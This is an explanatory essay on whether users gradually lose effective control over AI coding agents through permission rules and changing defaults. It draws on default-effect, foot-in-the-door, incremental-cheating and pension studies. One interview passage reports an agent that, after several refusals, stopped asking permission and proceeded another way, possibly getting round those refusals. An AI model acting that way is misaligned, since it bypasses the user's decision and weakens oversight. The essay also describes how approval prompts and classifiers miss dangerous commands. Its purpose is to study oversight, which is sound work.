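# Incremental defaults and the gradual loss of user control to AI systems

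## What it means to lose control in small steps

Software often gains freedom to act for a person a little at a time. Someone leaves a default setting unchanged, or grants a permission once and never reviews it, and after enough such steps the program does things its user does not remember agreeing to. Privacy and computer security researchers have studied this pattern in phones and browsers for years. It matters more with artificial intelligence (AI), because AI products now edit files, run commands and send messages by themselves. People may be losing control over these products gradually and unintentionally. They may also be handing over decisions for good reasons, and be able to take them back. Some people make the larger claim that whole societies could lose control of AI in the same gradual way.

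### One developer, four steps

Coding agents are the clearest example. A hypothetical developer might use Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on the user's computer. At first, Claude Code asks permission before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or reach the network, and the developer reads and answers each request. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical request, to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`. The developer can approve it, approve it and not be asked again about commands of that kind, approve it and switch to "auto mode", or refuse.

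After a week of approving Claude Code's requests one at a time, the developer picks "don't ask again". Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that project. Some weeks later, tired of similar requests, the developer writes a few broader rules by hand, including one that allows any command beginning with `python`. Although this rule looks like just another item on the list, it is essentially equivalent to allowing any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), because Python will run whatever code it receives.

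Then the requests stop, either because the developer chooses auto mode, in which a second AI model (a "classifier") reviews actions in their place, or because the developer does nothing and auto mode becomes the default. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to its current documentation, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when someone works in a terminal, after a one-time notice. A person who installs Claude Code today will usually skip the earlier steps unless they select "Manual mode".

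The last step, auto mode, partly reverses an earlier one. It ends the developer's part in approving actions, but it also suspends the widest permission the developer gave. Auto mode sets aside rules as broad as the `python` one so that those commands also go through the classifier, and it restores the rules when the developer leaves the mode.

### Control that exists and control that works

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. In Claude Code, the default was once manual approval and is now auto mode. User control is a user's ability to know what a system does, to stop or change it, and to revoke its permissions. Oversight is using that control to check what the system does and intervene when needed.

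Academic definitions of oversight tend to be stricter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) requires an organisation to assign people to oversight and train them for it, and judges the result by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. Nobody assigned or trained the developer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user of an agent has to do their own work while judging whether each step is safe. The developer's oversight can still be judged by how much harm it prevents, and clicking "yes" may prevent none.

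Most of the argument depends on the distinction between nominal and effective control. Nominal control exists in the settings or the rules, whether or not anyone uses it well. Effective control actually catches errors and changes outcomes. The "no" option in the developer's prompt is nominal control. By the criteria in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), making it effective requires that the developer have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, command over their own attention and actions, and an intention to do the job properly.

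Any of these can fail while the button is still there. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115. The interviews include several such failures. One practitioner with three hours to deliver something said they were "not going to read anything". Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If it did not, refusing had become what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to make a difference, like a stop button that does not work.

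Users can also lose effective control when the settings stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation weakens the skills needed to oversee it, so a developer who still answers every request by hand may be catching fewer problems than they did a year ago.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that users lose effective control in a series of steps, accepting each with little thought, until they reach a level of control they would have refused if it had been offered in a single step.

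Stated this way, the hypothesis can fail in three ways. Effective control has to fall, and a drop in the number of approvals is not enough by itself. The fall has to come in several steps that the user hardly weighed, so a single switch or a series of careful decisions would count against the hypothesis. The user also has to object to the result. One way to test this is to show the developer the full list of saved rules and ask whether they would have agreed to all of it on the first day. If most people in that position would say yes, the hypothesis is wrong about them, even if they gave each step little thought.

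A person can accept every step in a series and still reject the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn in which this happens. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each step up, with the money, to staying where he is. But setting 1,000 would be excruciating, and he prefers setting 0 to it no matter how much money he would receive. His preferences form a loop, and if he follows them week by week, he ends up at a setting he finds unacceptable.

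The developer is in a similar position to Quinn's man, who accepts small increases in electric current in exchange for money. Each new rule saves the developer a few seconds per request but slightly raises the chance that the agent does something harmful unseen. But Quinn's man can never permanently return to a lower setting, whereas the developer can delete a rule in moments and stays stuck only by never doing so. Quinn's man can also compare all the settings once a week, so he knows what the high ones feel like, while the developer may learn what a broad rule permits only when something goes wrong.

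A user who weighed each step carefully could lose as much control as one who did not. Erosion therefore means a fall in effective control that the user did not knowingly choose, or would not choose on reflection. The hypothesis concerns erosion that happens through small steps taken carelessly.

There is some reason to think that users accept small steps that add up to something they would refuse. More than half of those who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yet a rule that allows any `python` command lets the agent open every file that the user's own account can open, unless a sandbox or other barrier prevents it. A developer could sincerely refuse such access and already have granted it. This is an inference from how such rules work, since the survey did not compare what people said they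 would refuse with what their settings allowed.

### Four rival explanations

Fewer approvals and broader permissions are what the hypothesis predicts. They are also what one would expect to see if nothing had gone wrong.

Users may supervise an agent less because it has improved. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that success on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled in late 2025 while employees stepped in less often. A user who relaxes for that reason is engaged in delegation, a deliberate transfer of decisions to a system that the user has reason to make and can revoke. Delegation is hard to distinguish from approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for approval. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave both explanations. They paid less attention after the agent had performed reliably several times,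 and they also said that the requests had come to look alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Good past results are a reason to trust an agent, but similar-looking requests are not, because they would reduce the user's attention even if the agent were getting worse.

Averages can also change because the mix of users changes. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and new users grant it less freedom than long-standing ones, so this growth could hide a real increase in the freedom that individuals grant. Comparing new users with experienced ones could show an increase even if no individual had changed, because those who reach their 750th session are the ones who stayed, and they may have been relaxed from the start. Only a study that follows the same people over time can show whether individuals change. In the Salerno survey, a third of those who answered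 the permission questions said they had become less careful, which suggests that the change isn't only in who the users are, though these answers rely on memory.

Users can also lose control through a vendor's decision. Anthropic changed the default in August 2026 in a single, deliberate decision and published its reasons. The result may still be erosion for a user who missed the notice, but there was no series of small steps, and a remedy aimed at users' habits would not address the cause. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code's old default pushed new users towards approving each action, so some of the later drift may just be people adjusting a strict setting to their taste. Users may also accept an automatic reviewer by choice, though a poor one, because they have few options. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and found that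 users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could neither see into nor much influence.

For experienced programmers, the alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that oversight has changed form. Anthropic found that users with more practice let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests a move from approving every action to watching and intervening. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, monitored it live and reviewed what it had done. A count of approved requests would miss most of this oversight. However, the developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Anthropic concedes that interruptions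 may have risen because experienced users attempt harder tasks. It adds that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because users can run it to see whether it works. People who let an agent manage their email or money have no comparable check.

These explanations can all be true of the same developer at different times, and each can hold alongside the hypothesis.

### Three tests

Erosion of control differs from delegation in whether the user knew they were handing over control, whether they can and do take it back, and whether they still catch errors.

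A user can know what a single step permits without knowing what all the steps together permit. Claude Code does comparatively well at explaining single steps. According to Anthropic's documentation, a prompt includes "don't ask again" only when it can show everything that answer would allow. But the text of a command is a poor guide to its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 reports of agents harming users' files, gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. Claude Code also lists all saved rules in one place, which helps users understand their combined effect only if they open the list.

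*Can the step be undone, and is it?* The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined let users change permissions later, an option that most of the 21 academic proposals in their survey overlook. So the step can often be undone. Testing whether users do undo it requires a reversal rate, meaning how often, in a given period, users withdraw a permission they once granted. A low rate is ambiguous, since contented users also leave their permissions in place. It becomes informative after a failure, or when a project begins to handle more sensitive material, because someone who had delegated deliberately would reconsider then. Withdrawing a permission also doesn't reverse actions already taken under it, such as deleting a file.

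The detection rate, the share of harmful or mistaken actions that a reviewer catches, is a useful measure of whether the user still catches errors. The approval rate, the share of an agent's requests that the user accepts, is a poor measure because most requests are harmless and should be approved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring the detection rate by planting known errors in the agent's output. Anthropic ran a trial of roughly this kind, in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The trial altered the text of one permission request, so it measured what people catch at the moment of approval. Someone who approves every request and then reads every change afterwards would have scored zero. Checking afterwards is good enough for a bad edit to a file, but too late for a leaked password.

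The explanations lead one to expect different results:

| Explanation | Did the user know? | Does the user go back? | Does the user still catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion in small steps | Each step at most, and not the total | Seldom, even after a failure | Fewer, though there are as many to catch |
| Justified trust | Yes | Yes, when the system gets worse | There are fewer to catch |
| Different users | No change for any one person | No change for any one person | No change for any one person |
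| Vendor's decision | Depends on the notice | Depends on how easy the old setting is to find | Any change follows the date of the switch |
| Watching instead of approving | Yes | Yes, by tightening limits when needed | About as many, at a later point |

Real cases will not always fit neatly into one row. A developer might deliberately switch to auto mode, knowing how to leave it, and then catch almost no dangerous commands themselves because the classifier blocks most of them first. That developer may well be safer than before, but has less effective control. This is delegation, because they chose it knowingly and can reverse it. If a default had moved the same developer to auto mode and they never noticed, it would be erosion, even though the agent would behave identically.

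## Why people keep a default, and for how long

When a new default moves developers into auto mode, they can switch back in seconds. Whether they do depends on why people keep defaults. Making the switch easier should help those who find it a nuisance, but it won't help those who have forgotten the setting exists. Those who have come to like the new mode have no reason to switch back.

### How strong defaults are

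In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment in which people imagined moving to a new state and said whether they would be organ donors there. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when non-donation was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The default in favour of donating therefore made little difference, while the default against it kept many people from an option they would probably have picked if asked.

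Adelina, Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found a default effect, whether or not the choice was permanent. They also repeated an older study on whether people agree to receive information about their health, and found no default effect.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Each study compared people who would get an option unless they declined it with people who would get it only if they asked. The average effect was d = 0.68, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.68 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group is above about three quarters of the other group. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of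 27 percentage points.

The results vary too much for the average, 0.68, to predict what a particular default in a particular product will do. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were clearly negative. Defaults can backfire. In a vaccination study that White and colleagues cite, 52% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when it was the default and 75% when it was not. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, but this explained only a little of the variation.

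### The dispute over publication bias

The average may also be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that do not. Researchers have debated this mostly for nudges in general, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Defaults are one kind. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults alone was 0.62. They saw signs of publication bias and calculated that severe bias would bring the overall average below 0.1, though they thought bias that severe was unlikely.

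Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined many statistical models of how publication might filter results, giving most weight to those that best predicted the data, and estimated an average effect size of 0.04 for nudges overall. For nudges that change how options are arranged, which include defaults, they estimated 0.12, or 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. Both estimates have uncertainty ranges from zero to above 0.4, so Maier and colleagues called the evidence on this category undecided.

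Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in a second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as an exception to the claim in their title, but they based that exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't an independent test.

One correction nearly eliminated the average effect of nudges in general but did not reduce the effect of defaults, which suggests that defaults differ from other nudges. Both Szaszi and colleagues and Jachimowicz and colleagues used trim and fill, a method that adds studies where the scatter of published results seems to have gaps. For nudges in general, it reduced the average to 0.08. For defaults, it added eight studies with large effects and raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. I² values this high make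 such tests unreliable, and Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about their own, so 0.80 is not a better estimate than 0.68.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reanalyses the data that Mertens and colleagues collected. About 91% of the published effects are positive. The critics' models assume that true effects form a symmetric bell curve, so a curve centred near zero requires a large number of unpublished negative effects. Those may exist, but it is also possible that most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, which would produce the same pattern without any missing studies. The published data are not enough to tell which is true. Maier and colleagues had already allowed that some nudges might work even if the average effect is zero.

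It is reasonable to believe that defaults often change what people end up with, but no single estimate of how much deserves much trust. A large experiment with a published analysis plan is more informative about a particular default than another average.

### Five reasons for staying

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that changing it takes effort. They have to work out what they want and then find the right form or settings page. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. Yet when Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much each default in the studies they reviewed relied on ease, the ratings did not predict the size of the effect. That may be because few of the studies made switching hard.

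People may also keep a default because they have little time to think. White and colleagues ran four experiments in which people could give money to a good cause, and the default was to give for some and not to give for others. Making giving the default led to more giving when people decided quickly, in some cases within a two-second limit, but had little or no effect when they had longer. People often answer permission requests in software just as quickly. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because defaults also have large effects on slow decisions. In a study that White and colleagues cite, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default and 50% when it was not.

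People may also read a default as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where the coders judged that a default looked like a recommendation. They also cite research in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. White and colleagues list a study of product settings in which sceptical consumers moved away from the default. Advice should matter most to people who cannot judge the options themselves. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, 2021) found that nudges of many kinds had more effect on consumers who knew less about the subject. A newcomer to coding agents may reasonably assume that the company behind one chose a sensible starting mode.

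A default can also become the point from which people judge gains and losses. Someone who regards an option as already theirs sees giving it up as a loss, and losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011) with a story about a home renovation. A contractor has fitted either cheap, inefficient light bulbs or expensive, efficient ones, and offers to swap them for free. Participants wrote down their thoughts and then chose. When the efficient bulbs were already in place, 20% chose the inefficient ones, compared with 44% when the inefficient bulbs were in place.

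Participants tended to think of the installed bulb's advantages earlier and to list more of them, and these differences statistically accounted for the default's effect. Their answers about whether they had taken the easy option, or followed what the contractor seemed to want, did not predict who kept the installed bulb. This is decent evidence that a default can change how people weigh the options, but weaker evidence against the other two explanations, since people may not know why they chose something and the imaginary swap cost nothing.

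Inattention differs from all of these because an inattentive person never considers the choice. Most experiments can't measure inattention well because they present participants with the choice and wait for an answer.

The last cause is lack of experience. People know what their default is like but can only guess how good the alternative is. If they underestimate it, they keep the default and never learn that they were wrong.

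### Paying people to change their search engine

To separate inattention and inexperience from real preference, researchers have to change a default that people use every day and then leave them alone. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues did this with Google and Microsoft's Bing in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). In spring 2024 they recruited US desktop users, 2,354 of whom installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start.

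Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned the Google users to groups. One group had to choose a default search engine and then got instructions for setting it. Only 1.2% chose to switch to Bing. Another group got an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, they got no further payment, and nobody reminded them or asked them to choose again. A third group got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose between Google and Bing.

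| What happened to the Google users | Bing's share of the whole group's searches at the end | Bing's share among those who took the offer |
|---|---|---|
| No change to their search engine | About 1% | No offer |
| Asked to choose at the start | 2.5% | No offer |
| Paid to use Bing for two weeks, then asked to choose | 22% | 35% |
| Paid to use Bing for two days, then left alone | 40% | 46% |

Among people who took the two-day offer, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. They could go back to Google by changing one setting, which they had changed themselves a few days earlier. Near the end, Allcott and colleagues asked some of those who had stayed with Bing why they had. Of these, 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort.

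The results for the two-week group show how much experience matters. Many of these people stayed with Bing when they had to choose again, so forgetting cannot explain their choice. Among those who had accepted $10, the average rating of Bing rose from −1.43 to about −0.9 on a scale from −2 ("Google is a lot better") to 2 ("Bing is a lot better"). Two thirds of the stayers in the exit survey said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Participants could give both answers, which differ because a person can get used to a product without learning anything about how good it is.

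Comparing the two paid groups gives a rough idea of how much forgetting adds to continued use of a default. Among people who took the offers, Bing kept 46% of searches when nobody asked them again and 35% when somebody did. The true difference is probably larger than eleven percentage points, because the people who were asked again had agreed to use Bing for two weeks rather than two days, and were probably less attached to Google to begin with.

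### A model of who switches

Allcott and colleagues describe these choices with a model that fits in a few symbols. Let *g* be how much better a user expects the other search engine to be, in dollars per two weeks, and let *c* be the cost of switching, spread over time and in the same units. A user switches only if they are paying attention and *g* is greater than *c*. A fraction φ of users never pay attention. Everyone else considers the choice in any two-week period with probability π. In the long run, the share of users who have left the default they started with is:

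(1 − φ) × (share of users for whom *g* > *c*)

From the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that φ is 34%, with a plausible range from 20% to 41%, and that π is 82%. They estimate that the cost of switching, *c*, is only 0.4 cents per two weeks. They infer this mainly from the people who had to choose at the start. If the bother of switching had been keeping many of them on Google, many would have switched when they were walked through the settings, but almost nobody did.

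In the model, experience changes *g*. Before trying Bing, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and afterwards $2.99. This 21-cent drop can matter because many users are nearly indifferent between the two search engines. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31% during the two paid weeks. Other users have strong preferences, and even with an offer of $25, about a quarter of searches stayed with Google.

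The estimates also suggest how long a default lasts. With π at 82%, about 18% of the users who ever pay attention have not reconsidered after two weeks, and about 3% after four. That fits the results for the group paid for two days, where Bing's share settled at about 40% after four weeks. After that, the remaining Bing users are mostly people who like it and people who never pay attention. In the model, the inattentive users never reconsider, but the experiment lasted only two months, and some of them might have reconsidered within a year.

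Although a third of users are inattentive, asking people to choose a search engine moved only 1.2% of them, because nearly all the inattentive users already had the one they would have picked. Inattention leaves people worse off only when the default differs from their preference. The few participants who started on Bing mostly used Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. When asked to choose, 14% of these Bing users switched to Google.

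Allcott and colleagues found that too many people stayed on Bing to be explained by users sensibly ignoring a low-stakes setting. If that were the explanation, users who strongly preferred Google should have noticed that they were on Bing and switched back, leaving only people who hardly minded, but the study did not find this pattern.

The participants were paid survey-takers, younger and better educated than Americans in general. All of them searched on desktop computers, and switching may be harder on a phone. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied data for a separate part of the study, though the result is not especially favorable to Bing.

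### What a default can do by itself

A default can keep people who aren't paying attention on an option they dislike. Allcott and colleagues used the model to predict that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points. The average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.

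A default can also change what people want by giving them experience they would not have sought out. The 38% of stayers who wanted to keep Bing had tried it for money and liked it, so they had not lost control. The 42% who forgot or did not bother to switch back are closer to gradually losing control, at least those who would have gone back to Google if someone had asked.

A default is weak against people who notice and dislike it. Most of those who took the two-day offer had switched back to Google within two months, without prompting. So a company that moves users to a new setting can expect those who notice and care to undo it, probably within weeks. If users would have chosen the new setting anyway, almost none will leave it.

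The 34% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI products. People using Bing saw its name on every results page, and they knew the default had changed because they had changed it. A user whose coding agent starts in a new mode may have seen only one notice, and an agent that no longer asks for permission gives them fewer reminders of the change. Inattention could well be more common among these users, but it could also be less common, since an agent that damages someone's files will get more of their attention than a mediocre search result.

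People are also likely to learn different things from different defaults. Every search is a small test of the search engine, so two weeks of Bing is a fair trial. In two weeks with an agent that runs commands without asking, a developer will learn how much time it saves but probably won't see the rare command that deletes the wrong folder. The developer could then prefer the setting for good reasons and still know very little about its risks.

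## Whether accepting one small step leads to the next

People's tendency to keep defaults explains at most one step. The hypothesis involves several, and a common explanation is that each step makes the next one easier to accept. For example, a developer who lets an agent run tests without asking permission may then be less hesitant to let it install software.

Psychologists have studied people who agree to a small request and later face a larger one, and people who cheat a little and then get the chance to cheat more. Economists have studied pension contributions that rise every year unless the saver objects. AI products involve both active agreement, as when a developer picks "don't ask again", and failure to object, as when a vendor changes a default and the developer leaves it in place.

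### A small request, then a large one

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on what they called the foot-in-the-door technique, asking for something small so that people will later agree to something large. In the first, they telephoned 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California. The large request was to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify the household products. Of the women the callers had not contacted before, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those they had asked three days earlier to answer a few questions about soap.

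One other group of women agreed to answer the questions but the caller never asked any, and 33% of them later accepted the large request. Another group only heard a description of the organisation, and 28% accepted. Knowing who was calling therefore made little difference, and carrying out the small request seems to have mattered more than agreeing to it.

In the second experiment, researchers asked people to put up a big, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide much of the front of their house. Only 17% agreed with no earlier request. Among people the researchers had asked two weeks earlier to display a small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed. Three more groups had earlier been asked to display a sign on another subject or to sign a petition, and about 47% of each group agreed to the big sign. All four of these groups agreed more often even though a different person made the second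 request. But each group had only 19 to 25 people, so the true percentages could be quite different.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, points out that these percentages include everyone who received the small request, even those who refused it. In the telephone experiment, about a third refused, and none of them later accepted the large request. Including them was the right choice because people who agree to a small request are probably more obliging to begin with and might have agreed to the large one anyway. The same problem would affect any study of permission records, since users who grant an agent several permissions may simply be more trusting.

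Later results are weaker. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the telephone experiment in Poland and Ukraine (*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, 2020). In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. They add that no later study has found an effect as large as the original. Fewer people agreed to the request in 2013 than in 2003, and almost everybody may now refuse to let a group of unknown men search their house, however the caller leads up to it.

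The best summary of the evidence is *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 37 foot-in-the-door results on requests to help other people or a good cause. On average, a small first request raised agreement with the second by 0.44 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.29 to 0.59. This effect is moderate, and smaller than the 0.68 that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults. The estimate may be too high, because one of two statistical tests suggested that some unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished, and half of the studies had 74 participants or fewer.

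Ferguson and colleagues included only studies in which both requests came in the same session. Their estimate therefore applies to requests made minutes apart, whereas users relax an agent's permissions over weeks or months. Freedman and Fraser's experiments, with gaps of three days and two weeks, would not have qualified. Meta-analyses from the 1980s covered longer gaps and found that the delay made little difference.

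Agreeing to one thing does not make people more agreeable in general. Ferguson and colleagues found that, in studies that did not use the foot-in-the-door technique, doing one good deed had almost no average effect on whether people did another. They suggest that the technique may work because the requests are all of one type and get larger. An agent's permission requests often follow the same pattern, which is a reason to take the comparison with foot-in-the-door seriously.

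There is also reason to doubt that accepting one small step leads a user to accept the next. The most popular explanation of the foot-in-the-door technique is self-perception, in which people who help without being pushed conclude that they are helpful and then act accordingly. In 1979 Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir tested this by asking people for a five-minute telephone discussion and, two days later, a 25-minute interview. Of those who had done the discussion for nothing, 64% agreed to the interview, compared with 33% of those who had received $1.50 for it and 45% of those who had no earlier request. Those who were paid had another explanation for having said yes. An agent's user also benefits from each permission, by saving time, and has no need to conclude that they are someone who trusts agents. However, Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*,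 concludes that several processes work together, including commitment and conformity, so the technique might still work on a user who is only trying to save time.

### Cheating by degrees

In the experiment most like supervising an agent, a reviewer approves a series of claims that become less and less honest. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people pictures of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. Participants earned more if they approved high estimates but risked a fine if a random check found the estimate too far off. Half of them saw estimates that stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14, while the other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. The group that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of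 them, and the group that saw the jump approved 24%.

Bazerman no longer believes this result, which would otherwise be good evidence for the hypothesis. In February 2025 he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers report on the data behind papers they wrote with Francesca Gino. He also reports that he never had access to the raw data. The finding should not count as evidence until someone reproduces it.

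*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) studied people's own cheating. Across four studies with several rounds each, it found that small transgressions led to larger ones because people justified their conduct. Big Think quotes the researchers' figures for what appears to be one of these experiments. In the first round, 50% of participants cheated to earn 25 cents a problem, and in the last round 60% cheated to earn $2.50 a problem. Only about 30% of people cheated in the last round if they had had no earlier opportunity to do so.

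Half of the participants in the gradual group cheated at the first opportunity, so most of the eventual cheaters did not need a series of steps to get started. The gap between 60% and 30% is more impressive, but part of it may come from learning, since people who had already cheated twice had some reason to think they would get away with it. A developer whose broad rule has caused no trouble for a month is in a similar position, and may relax further because of that experience rather than a need to justify the first step.

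Other experiments contradict the idea of a gradual slide. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs reports on four experiments from which the researchers concluded that people tend to enter corruption in one jump. Ferguson and colleagues pooled 132 results from studies in which people first did, remembered or imagined something bad, and found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. In some conditions, people made up for it by behaving better afterwards. The pooled studies looked at a single earlier act, though, while Welsh and colleagues looked at a series that got worse, so both findings could be right.

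The evidence on cheating doesn't apply well to software, because a developer who saves a permission rule has no wrongdoing to excuse. But the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that researchers prevented cheating in one experiment by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the opportunity to cheat. If something similar holds for permissions, a reminder of what could go wrong would help most when an agent offers "don't ask again".

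### Pension contributions that rise every year

Pension plans offer a better test because they involve real money and each step takes effect unless someone objects. Many American employers enrol new staff in a retirement account called a 401(k) and then automatically raise their contributions, usually by 1% of income a year up to a ceiling. Someone who does nothing for several years could be contributing far more than they would have agreed to on their first day. This is almost a pure incremental default, although its purpose is to help the employee.

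Early research suggested that most employees accept automatic increases in their retirement contributions. In 2013 Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler reported that about 85% took part when the annual increase was the default, compared with about 25% when they had to ask for it. But for all except one of the plans, the data ended before the first increase was due, so some of the 85% might have opted out when it arrived.

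Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, checked whether contributions actually rose. They looked at 21 plans and counted the employees who were still at the firm on each date. They also cite figures for plans run by the investment company Vanguard, which show more people accepting:

| Plans | Accepted the first increase | Accepted the second | Accepted the third |
|---|---|---|---|
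| 21 plans studied by Choi and colleagues | 43% | 36% | 29% |
| Vanguard plans (after one, two and three years in the job) | 63% | 63% | 60% |

In the 21 plans, more than half of employees avoided the first increase, and acceptance fell with each later one. If accepting one increase made people readier to accept the next, the share accepting should have held steady, or grown as refusers changed their minds. Roughly one in six of those who accepted the first increase must have dropped out by the second. The true figure is probably higher, because the 36% who accepted the second increase include some who had refused the first. Staff turnover makes this calculation rough, but these employees seem to have become less willing with each step.

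The Vanguard figures look more like inertia. Most people accepted the first increase, and the share barely changed over the next two years, so there is no sign here either that accepting one increase made people more likely to accept the next. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their 21 plans may have been more aware of when each increase was due. They do not test this, but it would explain why employees resisted the same kind of default more in those plans than in the Vanguard plans.

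In the United Kingdom, the minimum pension contribution under automatic enrolment rose from 2% of income to 5% and then to 8%, and the share of people opting out did not rise significantly. Incremental defaults are meant to produce this result, but employees may have accepted each increase because refusing had become more expensive, rather than out of habit. They could not stay at the old rate, because the default was also the lowest rate allowed. Anyone who refused an increase had to leave the pension altogether and lose their employer's contribution, which had risen from 1% of income to 3%.

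Choi and colleagues also found that most of the increases would have happened anyway, since employees without automatic increases raised their own contributions over time. After allowing for this and for people who left their jobs and withdrew their savings, they found that adding automatic increases to automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.2% of income. Judging the default by the yearly rise in contributions would therefore have greatly exaggerated its effect. Records of users broadening an AI's permissions could mislead in the same way, since some users would have broadened them without any encouragement from the product.

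### Why AI permissions may meet less resistance

An increase in pension contributions immediately reduces the saver's pay. For an employee who earns $4,000 a month, an extra 1% takes $40 before tax out of each month's pay. The smaller payment regularly reminds the employee of the default, and the employee can easily judge whether the money would be more useful now.

The resistance seen in pension plans is weak evidence that users will resist broader permissions. Savers had to give up money to accept the default, which gave them a reason to resist it. Relaxing a permission saves developers time immediately and adds a risk they rarely see, so they have less reason to accept the inconvenience of refusing.

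How noticeable a permission is depends on what it allows. A user who lets an agent send messages will hear from the recipients, but one who lets it read every file in a folder may see no trace of this in their daily work. Users also notice when they grant a permission, because they have to click something, but afterwards the only sign may be that the request no longer appears.

The pension evidence suggests that users would push back against permissions with a visible downside, such as letting an agent spend money, because each purchase shows up on a bank statement. All of this is an inference from how the permissions work. The pension studies did not measure how people respond to AI products, and Choi and colleagues only suggest awareness as a possible reason for the low acceptance they found.

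Software users are in a similar position to the British saver when a vendor makes a permission a condition of using the product. They must accept the permission or give up the product, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what they wanted. A user who can refuse the permission and keep everything else is more like the American saver who declines an increase.

### A slide without momentum
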